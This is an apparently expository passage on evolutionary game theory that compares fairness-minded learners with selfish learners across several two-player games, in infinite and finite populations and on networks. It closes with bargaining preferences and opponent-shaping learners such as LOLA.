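Mutual defection traps the learner when (S + T)/2 is at most P. If the partner always defects, the pair never reaches mutual cooperation, so the joint payoff is an average of S + T and 2P and cannot exceed 2P, however much the learner changes its strategy. The trap remains even if the partner also seeks a higher joint payoff, because each player judges its own changes while treating the other's strategy as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma with P = 3, two defectors earn 6 between them. If one of them cooperates, the total drops to 5, although it would rise to 8 if both did.

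A learner may still escape mutual defection if its partner reciprocates, because its cooperation then leads to some rounds of mutual cooperation. But a selfish learner that always defects has no incentive to start reciprocating while its partner also defects.

### Winning without an escape route

The prisoner's dilemma with P = 3 and the stag hunt with R = 4 both have this trap. Once both players always defect, no combination of the two rules gets them out. FMTL still takes over at long horizons in both games because pairs with an FMTL learner fall into the trap less often, which raises the rule's average payoff as much as escaping would.

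A simplified case shows why FMTL helps pairs avoid the trap. Suppose the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds regardless of what the learner does. In the stag hunt with R = 4, the learner's own payoff is 4y if it cooperates and 2 + y if it defects, so a selfish learner moves towards cooperation only when y is above two thirds. The joint payoff is 3 + 5y if the learner cooperates and 4 − y if it defects, so an FMTL learner applying the joint-payoff test moves towards cooperation whenever y is above one sixth. When y is between these two values, the selfish learner moves towards defection while the FMTL learner applying this test moves towards cooperation.

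The same calculation for the other stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma gives:

| Game | Selfish learner cooperates more if | Joint-payoff test favours cooperating more if |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, R = 5 | y is above 1/2 | Always |
| Stag hunt, R = 4 | y is above 2/3 | y is above 1/6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, P = 3 | Never | y is above 1/4 |

Random strategies cooperate about half the time, so a typical starting pair is at the selfish threshold in the stag hunt with R = 5 and below it in the one with R = 4. This fits the selfish pairs' success rates of 63% and 38%, respectively. The calculation ignores reciprocity, so it can suggest which way learning tends to go but cannot predict the percentages.

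It also suggests why FMTL so often fails in the prisoner's dilemma with P = 3. A typical partner's cooperation rate starts well above the one-quarter threshold, but a selfish partner then cooperates less. This creates a payoff gap, which the FMTL learner narrows by reducing its own cooperation. Once the partner cooperates in less than a quarter of rounds, the joint-payoff test also favours defection.

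About 80% of mixed pairs in this game fail to reach the efficient outcome, so FMTL can take over without making cooperation common. Selfish pairs earn about 3.03 each on average and mixed pairs about 3.20, out of a possible 4. If two FMTL learners do no better than a mixed pair, FMTL would replace selfish learning because it fails slightly less often, but a population made up entirely of FMTL learners would still mostly defect.

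### Incomplete success in the stag hunt with R = 5

In the stag hunt with R = 5, the alternation payoff of 2.5 exceeds P = 2, so an FMTL learner can always leave mutual defection. One mixed pair in ten still ends without an efficient outcome. McAvoy and colleagues attribute such failures to fair but inefficient outcomes that one player alone cannot improve. Mutual defection is such an outcome when R = 4, but Proposition 3 rules out that explanation when R = 5.

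Other outcomes also fit the description. Suppose both players use (0, 0, 0, 1), cooperating only after mutual defection. If they open with the same move, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each averages (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. The selfish player cannot do better, because its partner cooperates only after a round in which both defected. For the same reason, the FMTL learner cannot raise the joint payoff above 7 per round, and it has no payoff gap to narrow. Both learners would stay there, each earning 1.5 less per round than under mutual cooperation. This example shows that such a resting point exists, but it does not show that the unsuccessful runs ended there.

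### Two snowdrift games that differ in one payoff

The two snowdrift games share R = 3, S = 0 and P = −1, and differ only in T. Selfish learners behave in much the same way in both, often settling into a pattern in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects. The cooperator gets 0 and would get −1 by defecting. The defector gets T, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Neither has a reason to change, and which player ends up cooperating depends on their starting strategies and chance.

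With T = 4, this pattern gives the pair a total of 4 per round, whereas mutual cooperation would give 6. Selfish pairs reach the efficient outcome in only 25% of runs and roughly equal payoffs in 27%. With an FMTL learner in the pair, these figures rise to 98% and over 99%.

The fairness test breaks the one-sided pattern. An FMTL learner who always cooperates with a defector earns 0 while its partner earns 4. Because this gap is so large, the learner judges candidates by fairness and accepts those that make it cooperate less. If it cooperates in a share z of rounds regardless of the partner's moves, the partner earns 5z − 1 by defecting and 3z by cooperating, so the partner does better by cooperating when z is below one half. At z = 0.4, the partner earns 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

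Lasting mutual cooperation also requires some reciprocity, but not much. Under the equilibrium conditions that McAvoy and colleagues list, the partner does best by always cooperating if the FMTL learner always cooperates after mutual cooperation and forgives a defection at most two-thirds of the time. Defecting on a cooperator raises the partner's payoff by only 1 in this game, so a moderate chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

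A few mixed runs stop at alternating cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The stopping rule can end a run before the pair finds an improvement, so these outcomes are not true resting points. If runs could continue longer, the 98% would presumably be higher.

With T = 9, a pair earns a total of 9 per round when one player defects and the other cooperates, compared with 6 when both cooperate. Selfish pairs usually settle on this one-sided outcome, which is now efficient, so FMTL can't raise the total. FMTL makes the players take turns defecting, so each averages 4.5 per round instead of one getting 9 and the other nothing. Only 22% of selfish pairs end with roughly equal payoffs, compared with over 99% of mixed pairs.

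### Why selection ignores unfairness within pairs

If people could choose between the rules before knowing who would end up as the cooperator, many would prefer FMTL in this last game. That preference has no effect in the replicator equation, which depends only on each rule's average payoff. Two selfish learners who split 9 and 0 average 4.5, the same as two players who take turns. One selfish learner's low payoff is offset by the other's high payoff, so the share of selfish learners in the population stays the same.

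FMTL cannot invade a population in which selfish pairs already earn the highest possible total. If that total is M, then a_SS = M/2. A mixed pair earns at most M, and in these games the FMTL learner gets no more than its partner, so a_FS is at most M/2. Therefore B = a_FS − a_SS is zero or negative. McAvoy and colleagues note that this holds for any evolutionary process that depends only on a type's average payoff, including models with chance and weak selection.

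The argument that selfish learning resists displacement applies only to rules that don't outearn selfish learners in mixed pairs. In the snowdrift game with T = 9, a player who always defected would teach a selfish partner to cooperate and would earn 9, twice what selfish learners average with each other.

Unfairness would also matter if reproduction or imitation did not rise linearly with payoff. Suppose success depends on the square root of payoff, as it might when extra food helps an animal less once it has plenty. Two players who each earn 4.5 then score 2.12 each, while players who earn 9 and 0 score 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. If all the unfair selfish pairs split their payoffs this way, the selfish rule would average about 1.64 against itself, and FMTL would have an advantage of about 0.48. If success instead depended on the square of payoff, because only the highest earners attract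 imitators, the unequal split would score higher on average and selfish learning would benefit.

Measured by average payoff, the two rules do almost equally well in the snowdrift game with T = 9. FMTL does slightly worse with selfish partners because its preference for fairness leads a few more pairs to end up in mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3 instead of 4.5. The contest is therefore bistable in principle, but the differences are tiny. If one extra run in a hundred ended in mutual cooperation, B would be −0.015, and a rare FMTL type would need about 150 time units to shrink to a tenth of its share. In a real population, chance could easily outweigh such weak selection, and McAvoy and colleagues point out that FMTL could spread by drift alone.

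The hero game is a second such case. A lone cooperator earns 3 and the defector 2, while two cooperators earn only 1 each. The hero is the player who leaves mutual cooperation by defecting, which raises both payoffs but the partner's more. In selfish pairs, one player often ends up always having the better role. Their payoffs are roughly equal in 32% of runs, but their total is the maximum of 5 in nearly all runs. Mixed pairs take turns and earn 2.5 each, so their average payoff is the same as that of selfish pairs.

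### When taking turns pays and selfish pairs miss it

An alternation payoff above R is not enough to protect selfish learning. The prisoner's dilemma with T = 9 also has one, but a player who cooperates with a defector earns −1, less than the 0 for mutual defection. The cooperator therefore does better by defecting, and the one-sided pattern collapses. Selfish pairs mostly end in mutual defection and reach the efficient outcome in 5% of runs, compared with over 99% for mixed pairs.

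An FMTL learner's two tests lead it to turn-taking, which satisfies both, even though the rule doesn't specify turn-taking as the best outcome. When both players cooperate, the pair earns 6 per round, so the joint-payoff test favours changes that produce rounds with only one cooperator, in which the pair earns 8. If the same player always defects in those rounds, the players' payoffs differ by 10, so the fairness test favours changes that even out the roles.

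Taking turns cooperating can also give the selfish partner no reason to deviate. The FMTL learner has to cooperate after a round in which it alone defected, and defect after a round in which it alone cooperated. The equilibrium conditions then require only that it cooperate at most 80% of the time after mutual defection. A partner that defects when it is its turn to cooperate earns 0 in that round because both players defect, but it would still gain overall if the learner resumed cooperation too readily.

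Selfish learners can miss the benefits of taking turns even when they have no reason to defect. McAvoy and colleagues tried a harmony game, in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, with R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0. Over 99% of selfish pairs settled on mutual cooperation and earned 1 each. When one of the two used FMTL, over 99% of pairs took turns and earned 1.25 each. The study reports no contest between the rules in this game, but these figures imply that B is about 0.25, so a rare FMTL type should be able to invade.

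### Estimated speeds of takeover

The success rates can also be used to estimate roughly how fast FMTL would spread at first. While FMTL is rare, its share grows at the rate B, so it takes about 2.3/B time units to multiply by ten. Estimating B requires an assumption about the runs that miss the efficient outcome. In the estimates below, these runs are assumed to end in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, and to give an average payoff of 2 per player in the snowdrift game, as both the one-sided pattern and turn-taking do. A success rate of "over 99%" is treated as 99%.

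Doubling every payoff in a game doubles B and halves the time without changing the players' situation. To make the games easier to compare, the last column rescales the payoffs in each game so that each player gets exactly 1 more from the efficient outcome than from mutual defection.

| Game | Estimated a_SS | Estimated a_FS | Estimated B | Time to grow tenfold | Time after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
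| Donation game | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 9 | 0.20 | 3.96 | 3.76 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Stag hunt, R = 5 | 3.89 | 4.70 | 0.81 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Stag hunt, R = 4 | 2.76 | 3.20 | 0.44 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| Snowdrift, T = 4 | 2.25 | 2.98 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, P = 3 | 3.03 | 3.20 | 0.17 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The dynamics in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 9 look four times as fast as in the donation game before rescaling, and about equally fast afterwards. In both games, FMTL makes success almost certain where selfish pairs would almost always fail. The dynamics are several times slower in the other four games, for different reasons. In the stag hunts, selfish pairs often succeed without help. In the snowdrift game, selfish pairs usually fail but still get a much higher payoff than from mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma with P = 3, FMTL usually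 fails.

The least certain entry is a_FS for the stag hunt with R = 5, because mixed pairs there cannot settle into mutual defection. If the unsuccessful pairs earned 3.5 each, as in the worked example, a_FS would be 4.85 and B would be 0.96. The time to grow tenfold would drop only from 2.8 to 2.4, so this uncertainty has little effect on the comparison.

The success rates exclude pairs of FMTL learners, so they can't be used to estimate A, which determines how quickly the last selfish learners disappear.

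### What happens at intermediate horizons

Selfish learning takes over in all eight games when the learning horizon is very short. The games differ in what happens between that phase and the long-horizon result. McAvoy and colleagues report these patterns:

| Pattern at intermediate horizons | Games |
|---|---|
| Bistable | Donation game; prisoner's dilemma, P = 3; stag hunt, R = 4; both snowdrift games |
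| Coexistence | Stag hunt, R = 5 |
| Bistable at some horizons, coexistence at others | Prisoner's dilemma, T = 9 |
| Bistable at some horizons, selfish learning takes over at others | Hero game |

The bistable phase lasts until about step 100 in the prisoner's dilemma with P = 3, compared with about step 60 in the donation game. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 9, FMTL becomes globally stable slightly before step 100.

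In the stag hunt with R = 5, B turns positive before A, the reverse of the order in the donation game. A likely reason is the very small σ of 0.01, at which a payoff gap of 0.03 makes an FMTL learner judge 99 candidates in 100 by fairness. Two FMTL learners therefore spend most of their early steps evening out their payoffs. A selfish learner paired with an FMTL learner spends every step raising its own payoff, which in a stag hunt often means cooperating more, and its partner follows to close the gap. This mixed pair may reach high payoffs sooner than two FMTL learners, although given enough time FMTL learners earn at least as much with each other.

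FMTL's slow learning is also a disadvantage in the snowdrift game with T = 9 and the hero game. Selfish pairs can settle as soon as one player has taken the better role, while a pair with an FMTL learner still has to learn to take turns. Selfish learning therefore has a substantial advantage at short horizons in both games, and FMTL never gets a higher average payoff later. If early payoffs began to determine which rule spread in a population of FMTL learners, selfish learning could quickly replace FMTL in either game. If long horizons later returned, there would be almost no pressure on the population to change back.

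## Small populations and fixed neighbours

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which a selfish learner can earn more than its FMTL partner while its rule dies out. This is impossible in a population of two, because there is only one pair and whoever earns more in it has the more successful rule. Real populations fall between these two sizes, and many individuals deal with the same few neighbours instead of partners drawn at random.

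### When nobody can meet themselves

Suppose m of N players use FMTL and the model pairs players at random. An FMTL learner then has only m − 1 possible partners with its own rule, because it cannot be its own partner. Traulsen and Hauert build this into the mean payoffs of the two types:

f_F = [(m − 1)a_FF + (N − m)a_FS]/(N − 1),

f_S = [m·a_SF + (N − m − 1)a_SS]/(N − 1).

As before, d = a_SF − a_FS is the selfish learner's lead in a mixed pair. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives

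**f_F − f_S = [(m − 1)A + (N − m − 1)B − d]/(N − 1).**

The terms come from comparing one FMTL learner with one selfish learner. Both can be paired with any of the other N − 2 players, against whom FMTL's advantage is A or B, as before. They can also be paired with each other, in which case the selfish learner's payoff is higher by d. This last pairing has no effect in an infinite population. With N = 2 it is the only possible pairing, so FMTL's advantage is −d, or a_FS − a_SF.

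Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations and found that such a strategy is "spiteful" in them. A player gains by lowering its competitors' payoffs as well as by raising its own, and lowering theirs helps more in smaller populations. For example, if a lone FMTL learner lowered a_SF by 0.1, the selfish learners' mean payoff would fall by 0.1 in a population of two, 0.025 in a population of five, and 0.001 in a population of 100.

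FMTL's advantage changes in equal steps as m rises, so it is smallest when either one FMTL learner or one selfish learner is present. If A and B are both positive, FMTL therefore has the higher mean payoff at every mixed composition exactly when

N > 2 + d/min(A, B).

Take the earlier invented matrix, with a_FF = 0.95, a_FS = 0.80, a_SF = 0.90 and a_SS = 0.10. A is 0.05, B is 0.70 and d is 0.10, so N must exceed 4:

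| Population size | FMTL's advantage with one FMTL learner | FMTL's advantage with one selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.048 |
| Infinite | 0.70 | 0.05 |

With three players, a lone selfish learner averages 0.90 against its two FMTL partners. Each FMTL learner earns 0.95 from the other and 0.80 from the selfish learner, an average of 0.875, so the selfish learner does better. Five players are enough for FMTL learners to earn more than selfish ones, whatever the mix of learners.

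The same inequality gives the threshold that Hilbe and colleagues report for extortion in the donation game. Win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than an extortioner once the population exceeds 1 + χ, where χ is the ratio that the extortioner enforces. With χ = 2, four players are enough. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, where any memory-one strategy could evolve, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, up to about ten players with the parameters they used. Average payoffs also rose with population size.

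### What chance adds

In a finite population, a rule with a higher mean payoff can still die out by chance. The usual measure of success is the fixation probability, the chance that a rule with a single user eventually takes over the population. If the two rules earn the same, each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose rule takes over, so the fixation probability is 1/N.

Other values depend on how players copy each other. In one process that Traulsen and Hauert analyse, a random player compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's rule with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns. The parameter w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 players copy at random, and at high w they almost always copy whoever earns more. If D_m is FMTL's advantage when m players use it, a lone FMTL learner's fixation probability is

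ρ_F = 1/[1 + Σ exp(−w(D₁ + … + D_i))],

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N − 1.

For the donation game at a long horizon, with A = 0, B = 0.93 and d = 0, the fixation probability is about 60% in a population of 100 with w = 1, whereas the infinite-population equation predicts certain takeover. Nearly all the risk of failure comes at the start. A lone FMTL learner earns 0.92 more than the others, but it still has a 28% chance of copying one of them before anyone copies it. With w = 0.1 the fixation probability drops to about 8%, still far above the 1% for a neutral strategy.

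The near-zero value of A matters more at the other end of the process, when only one selfish learner is left. In a finite population, that learner has no other selfish learner to meet, so B has no effect on it. If A is exactly zero, it earns the same as everyone else when d is also zero, and more when d is even slightly positive, whatever the size of the population. The lead is tiny, at 0.0001 with d = 0.01 and 100 players.

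The fate of the last selfish learner then depends on chance and is usually settled quickly. When payoffs are equal, the next change is as likely to eliminate selfish learning as to produce a second selfish learner. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, FMTL takes about 970 time units to rise from 99% to 99.9%. Chance also makes the sign of A less important. If A were −0.01, the equation would predict coexistence with 1.1% selfish learners, but in a population of 100 that is about one player, and coexistence ends when that player switches. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time to fixation in coexistence games grows exponentially with population size, so a mix this lopsided could last only in a very large population.

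Chance can also carry a rare rule across the threshold in the bistable case. Traulsen and Hauert derive a "one-third rule" for large populations under weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on who is copied. A lone learner's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the threshold share is below one third, which for FMTL means

A + 2B > 0.

Intuitively, an invader meets its own type about one third of the time on average over the course of an invasion. With A = 0.3 and B = −0.1, FMTL needs more than 25% of an infinite population to spread, yet selection slightly favours a lone FMTL learner in a finite one. In the donation game, selection starts to favour a lone FMTL learner somewhat before B turns positive at about the 60th learning step. The benefit is small, however, and when w is large compared with 1/N, the replicator result applies again and a rare type below the threshold almost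 never takes over.

Another way to compare FMTL with selfish learning is by how likely each is to replace the other when it starts with one user. In the copying process above, FMTL is more likely to replace selfish learning than the reverse, at any intensity of selection, if its advantages at all mixed compositions add up to a positive number. For the invented matrix, the sum is −0.10 with two players and 0.275 with three. A population of three is therefore large enough to favour FMTL in this sense, although a lone selfish learner there earns more than its two partners.

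### Neighbours instead of random partners

On a regular network, every player has the same number of neighbours, k, and interacts only with them. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, showed that, under certain conditions, such a population still follows a replicator equation, but with different payoffs. Under "death–birth" updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. The process can also describe imitation, in which a random player drops its learning rule and adopts a neighbour's. For FMTL and selfish learning, the payoffs within each type stay the same, while a_FS becomes a_FS + h and a_SF becomes a_SF − h, where

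h = [(k + 1)(a_FF − a_SS) + a_FS − a_SF]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Both of FMTL's advantages therefore shift by the same amount, from A to A + h and from B to B + h. McAvoy and colleagues apply this transformation to learning rules and rearrange the differences. In the notation used here, their rearrangement amounts to

**h = [k(a_FF − a_SS) + A + B]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].**

The derivation requires weak selection, k above 2 and an infinitely large network. It also uses an approximation that ignores any direct influence of a neighbour's neighbour on a player. The approximation works well on large random regular networks, which have few short loops, but is less reliable where a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours.

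The new term, a_FF − a_SS, arises because players of the same type cluster. A new player appears next to its parent, or an imitator next to its model. Under weak selection, these clusters form much faster than the overall shares change. If a share x of the population uses FMTL, the share of FMTL learners among an FMTL learner's neighbours settles at

[(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1).

When FMTL is very rare, an FMTL learner with k neighbours meets its own rule in about 1/(k − 1) of its interactions, which is half for three neighbours and one ninth for ten. Selfish learners also meet each other more often than under random pairing. Each rule's payoff against itself therefore matters more than in a well-mixed population.

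### A short horizon with three neighbours or ten

The following payoffs are invented to represent a short learning horizon:

| Payoff to | Partner uses FMTL | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| FMTL | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Selfish learner | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A and B are both −0.1, so FMTL dies out under random pairing. On a network, its modified advantage is −0.1 + h at every share:

| Neighbours | h | Modified advantage | Result |
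|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | FMTL takes over |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | FMTL takes over |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | Neutral |
| 6 | 0.079 | −0.021 | Selfish learning takes over |
| 10 | 0.043 | −0.057 | Selfish learning takes over |

The change at five neighbours matches a rule from Ohtsuki and Nowak, who find that cooperation wins a donation game under death–birth updating when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. This matrix is a donation game with 0.2 added to every payoff. Using FMTL lowers a player's own payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.5, so b/c is 5.

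With five neighbours, the modified payoffs give a tie, although clustering alone would slightly favour FMTL. A rare FMTL learner meets its own rule a quarter of the time and earns 0.225 on average, more than the 0.2 that selfish learners earn from each other. The tie arises because players compete only for places next to their own. A selfish learner competing for a dead FMTL learner's place had been earning 0.7 from that neighbour, while an FMTL learner competing for a dead selfish learner's place had been earning only 0.1. The selfish learner's lead within a mixed pair therefore still has some effect on a network, as it does in a small population.

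Networks can help FMTL even when it would win without them. In the donation game at a long horizon, h is about 0.93 with three neighbours, which makes the modified A clearly positive. The long final stage disappears because the last selfish learners still have selfish neighbours about half the time.

### How much depends on the updating rule

A small change to the model can remove the support that FMTL gets from a network. Under birth–death updating, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* that this differs from death–birth updating only in the order of the two events, yet population structure never helps cooperation under birth–death updating. They find this troubling because natural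 populations don't follow either order strictly.

For the two learning rules, Ohtsuki and Nowak's birth–death formula reduces to h = (A + B)/(k − 2), so the payoffs of each rule against itself no longer have a separate effect. In the invented case with three neighbours, h is −0.2 and FMTL's advantage falls from −0.1 to −0.3. A favourable starting arrangement would not help, because Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) found in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that birth–death updating never favours cooperation, whatever the initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

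If an imitating player compares itself with one random neighbour before deciding whether to copy it, the weak-selection result is the same as for birth–death updating. If it instead chooses among its own rule and those of all its neighbours in proportion to their fitness, cooperation in a donation game needs b/c above k + 2, which makes the invented case with three neighbours an exact tie. Whether a sparse network helps FMTL therefore depends on how players choose whom to copy and how many neighbours they have.

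### Finite and uneven networks

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, give a condition for networks of any size. It covers weighted networks in which every player spends the same total time interacting but may divide that time unevenly. Under death–birth updating and weak selection, FMTL is more likely to replace selfish learning than the reverse if

σ(a_FF − a_SS) > a_SF − a_FS, with σ = (κ + 1 − 4κ/N)/(κ − 1).

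Here κ is the "effective degree", which equals k on a regular network with equal weights. In the invented case σ must exceed 1.5, so a network where everyone has three neighbours needs more than 12 players. Such a network must have an even number of players, so the minimum is 14.

On an uneven network, the effective degree can be much lower than the average number of neighbours, because players who concentrate on a few partners strongly influence it. Allen and colleagues give an example of a 30-player network with an average of 5.6 neighbours per player but an effective degree of about 2.47. On that network σ is about 2.1, compared with 1.24 on a regular network of 30 players with six neighbours each. With the invented payoffs, the higher value favours FMTL and the lower one favours selfish learning.

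### Can sparse networks shorten the learning horizon?

McAvoy and colleagues conclude that, under death–birth updating, FMTL remains globally stable on any regular network with k above 2 in the games where it is globally stable under random pairing. In those games, two FMTL learners earn more than two selfish learners, so h is positive. They also suggest that FMTL may need a shorter learning horizon on a network than under random pairing, especially if k is small. In the donation game, this is plausible even for horizons below 20 steps, where A and B are both negative but two FMTL learners already earn more than two selfish learners.

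Both conclusions come from putting rule payoffs into Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula. McAvoy and colleagues did not simulate learners on a network, and they give no figure for how much shorter the horizon would be. Their rule payoffs are for isolated pairs, but a player on a network has several partners at once. The formula applies directly if the player learns a separate strategy for each neighbour and has n learning steps with each before anyone is replaced. If the player must use one strategy with all neighbours, a change that rewards one neighbour's cooperation could also let another exploit the player by defecting, and the four payoffs would have to be measured again.

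## Other learning rules under the same test

The signs of A and B still determine the outcome when other learning rules compete, with the new rule in place of FMTL and the established rule in place of selfish learning. A learner can depart from plain selfishness in many other ways, some of which raise its payoff at its partner's expense, so FMTL's success does not show that selection among learning rules favours cooperation in general.

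### Sensitivity to payoffs

The selfish learners that compete with FMTL never misjudge a candidate strategy. Couto and colleagues let selfish learners differ in how reliably they choose the better option. They mainly study one-shot games, in which a learner switches between cooperating and defecting instead of adjusting a memory-one strategy. At each learning step, one of the two players compares its current move with the alternative, treating the partner's move as fixed. If the alternative would earn Δ more, the player switches with probability

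1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The parameter β is the learner's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the learner picks either move with equal probability, and at high β it almost always picks the better move. In the long run β evolves, because learners with higher average payoffs have more offspring, which inherit their β with occasional small changes.

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. A learner therefore cooperates in a share 1/(1 + exp(β)) of the steps, which is 12% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 5. The average payoffs follow directly:

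| Payoff to | Partner has β = 5 | Partner has β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with β = 5 | 0.007 | 0.232 |
| Learner with β = 2 | −0.106 | 0.119 |

With β = 5 as the new rule, A and B are both 0.11, so this rule takes over. A higher sensitivity wins every such contest in this game because it saves the learner the cost of cooperating and has no effect on the partner. As β rises from zero, the population's average payoff falls from 0.5 towards 0. Couto and colleagues find that sensitivity also keeps rising and payoffs fall in most prisoner's dilemmas.

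The exceptions are prisoner's dilemmas in which T is only slightly above R. In these games, a partner gains little by defecting on a cooperator, so a learner that sometimes cooperates gets more cooperation in return. Sensitivity then stops rising at a finite value.

Their snowdrift example has R = 1, S = 0.1, T = 1.5 and P = 0. Each player would like to defect while the other cooperates. Solving the model for sensitivities of 2 and 16 gives these payoffs:

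| Payoff to | Partner has β = 2 | Partner has β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with β = 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Learner with β = 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

In a mixed pair, the less sensitive learner earns more than its partner because it is less likely to stay in the worse role, that of the lone cooperator. Switching to defection from that role would lower its payoff by 0.1, but it still switches 45% of the time it gets the chance. Both players then defect, and the more sensitive partner switches to cooperation 83% of the time it gets the chance. The less sensitive learner ends up in the better role 42% of the time and in the worse one 35% of the time.

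With the less sensitive learner as the new rule, A is −0.011 and B is 0.009. Neither type can displace the other, and the population settles with less sensitive learners making up about 45% of it. When β can take any value and changes in small steps, β settles near 5.58, where learners still make frequent mistakes.

Couto and colleagues predict these outcomes from invasion fitness, which is the payoff of a rare learner with sensitivity y in a population with sensitivity x, minus what the residents earn from each other. This is B, with y as the new rule and x as the established one. Swapping the two sensitivities gives −A, so the two comparisons determine the outcome of any contest. In the snowdrift game, a population with sensitivity 5.58 stays there because B is negative for every nearby sensitivity.

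In the stag hunt example, sensitivity first rises to about 3.01. There, B is positive for both more and less sensitive learners, so the population splits. One group becomes less sensitive until it chooses almost at random, while the other becomes highly sensitive and responds to whatever its partner does. This happens only in stag hunts where mutual defection is the safer equilibrium, the one that two sensitive learners tend to choose. Near-random learners sometimes cooperate anyway, and their sensitive partners then cooperate too. The split raises average payoffs, so selection helps the population here, although no learner gives any weight to its partner's payoff.

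Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules, and under each of them finite sensitivities evolve in some games. Their repeated-game extension is only a sketch, in which players choose between always-defect and tit-for-tat. Depending on how players discount the future, it produces every pattern found in the one-shot games. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, learners cannot reward cooperation with cooperation, so most of the cooperation comes from mistakes, which selection removes. The prisoner's dilemma result therefore does not contradict the success of FMTL.

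### Fair-minded bargainers

Economists have studied competition between motives for longer. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which players choose according to their preferences but reproduce according to their material payoffs. A preference for fairness can spread if the behaviour it causes raises those payoffs. Güth and Yaari applied the approach to the ultimatum game and found that a willingness to reject small offers could outcompete selfishness. Their result required players to see each other's type, since a proposer makes a better offer only if it expects a small one to be rejected.

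Most later work assumes that players reach an equilibrium for their preferences straight away. Torsell replaces that assumption with learning, and his players do not know each other's type. In his bargaining game, where two players divide 10 units by demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5, a fair-minded player values

own share − 0.25 × (difference between the shares).

Both types keep a running estimate of how often the partner makes each demand and choose the best demand given that estimate. In the totals given earlier, a fair-minded player with a fair-minded partner got 234 and a selfish player got 223, so A is 11. With a selfish partner, the totals were 236 and 228, so B is 8. Both are positive, so the fair-minded type takes over.

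Unlike an FMTL learner, a fair-minded player also earns more than its selfish partner, by 13, because it is slower to back down. Suppose a player expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player retreats to 2.5 once it thinks a demand of 7.5 is more than 50% likely. A fair-minded player values accepting 2.5 while its partner takes 7.5 at only 1.25, so it retreats only when it thinks that demand is more than about 71% likely. About 90% of mixed pairs settle on equal shares. The fair-minded player gets the larger share in 7% of pairs, and the selfish player does in 2%. The larger share is 5 units more per round than the smaller one, so over 50 rounds this difference of five percentage points accounts for nearly all of the 13.

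Fair-minded pairs do better than selfish pairs for another reason, which is that they agree sooner. Every stable agreement divides all 10 units, so a pair loses payoff only while its demands clash or leave something unclaimed. Two fair-minded players agree after about 2.8 rounds on average, and two selfish players after about 6.1. An equilibrium analysis would not show this advantage, because all the pairings have the same three equilibria.

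The lead in mixed pairs also matters in small populations. There, the fact that a player cannot be its own partner can put FMTL at a disadvantage, but it helps fair-minded players, who would have the higher mean payoff even in a population of two. Torsell simulated 1,000 populations of 200 with random starting shares. The fair-minded type took over in 990 of them, and the other ten all began with very few fair-minded players.

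Selection in this game favours even stronger preferences for equality. If players subtract the whole difference between the shares instead of a quarter of it, two such players each earn the maximum of 250 when paired. Against a player with the milder preference, such a player earns 244 and the partner earns 243. With the stronger preference as the new rule, A is 250 − 243 = 7 and B is 244 − 234 = 10.

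These players give no weight to the joint payoff. They resemble the altered version of FMTL that combines fairness with selfishness, which gets stuck at mutual defection in the donation game. In Torsell's game, an equal split is also efficient, so a dislike of inequality is enough. Torsell cautions that people interact in many different ways, and that the same preference could be a handicap in some of them.

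### Learners that anticipate how a partner learns

A learner can also pursue its own payoff alone but take into account that its partner is learning. In machine learning this is called opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. The usual comparison is a naive learner, a selfish learner that treats its partner's strategy as fixed and changes its own in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. If X has strategy p and a naive partner Y has strategy q, then Y's next strategy is

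q + η∇π_Y(p, q),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to q and η sets the size of the step. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA learner does not maximize π_X(p, q). It maximizes its payoff after the partner's next step,

π_X(p, q + η∇π_Y(p, q)).

The player's own strategy p now appears twice, because it affects both the payoff and the direction in which the partner moves.

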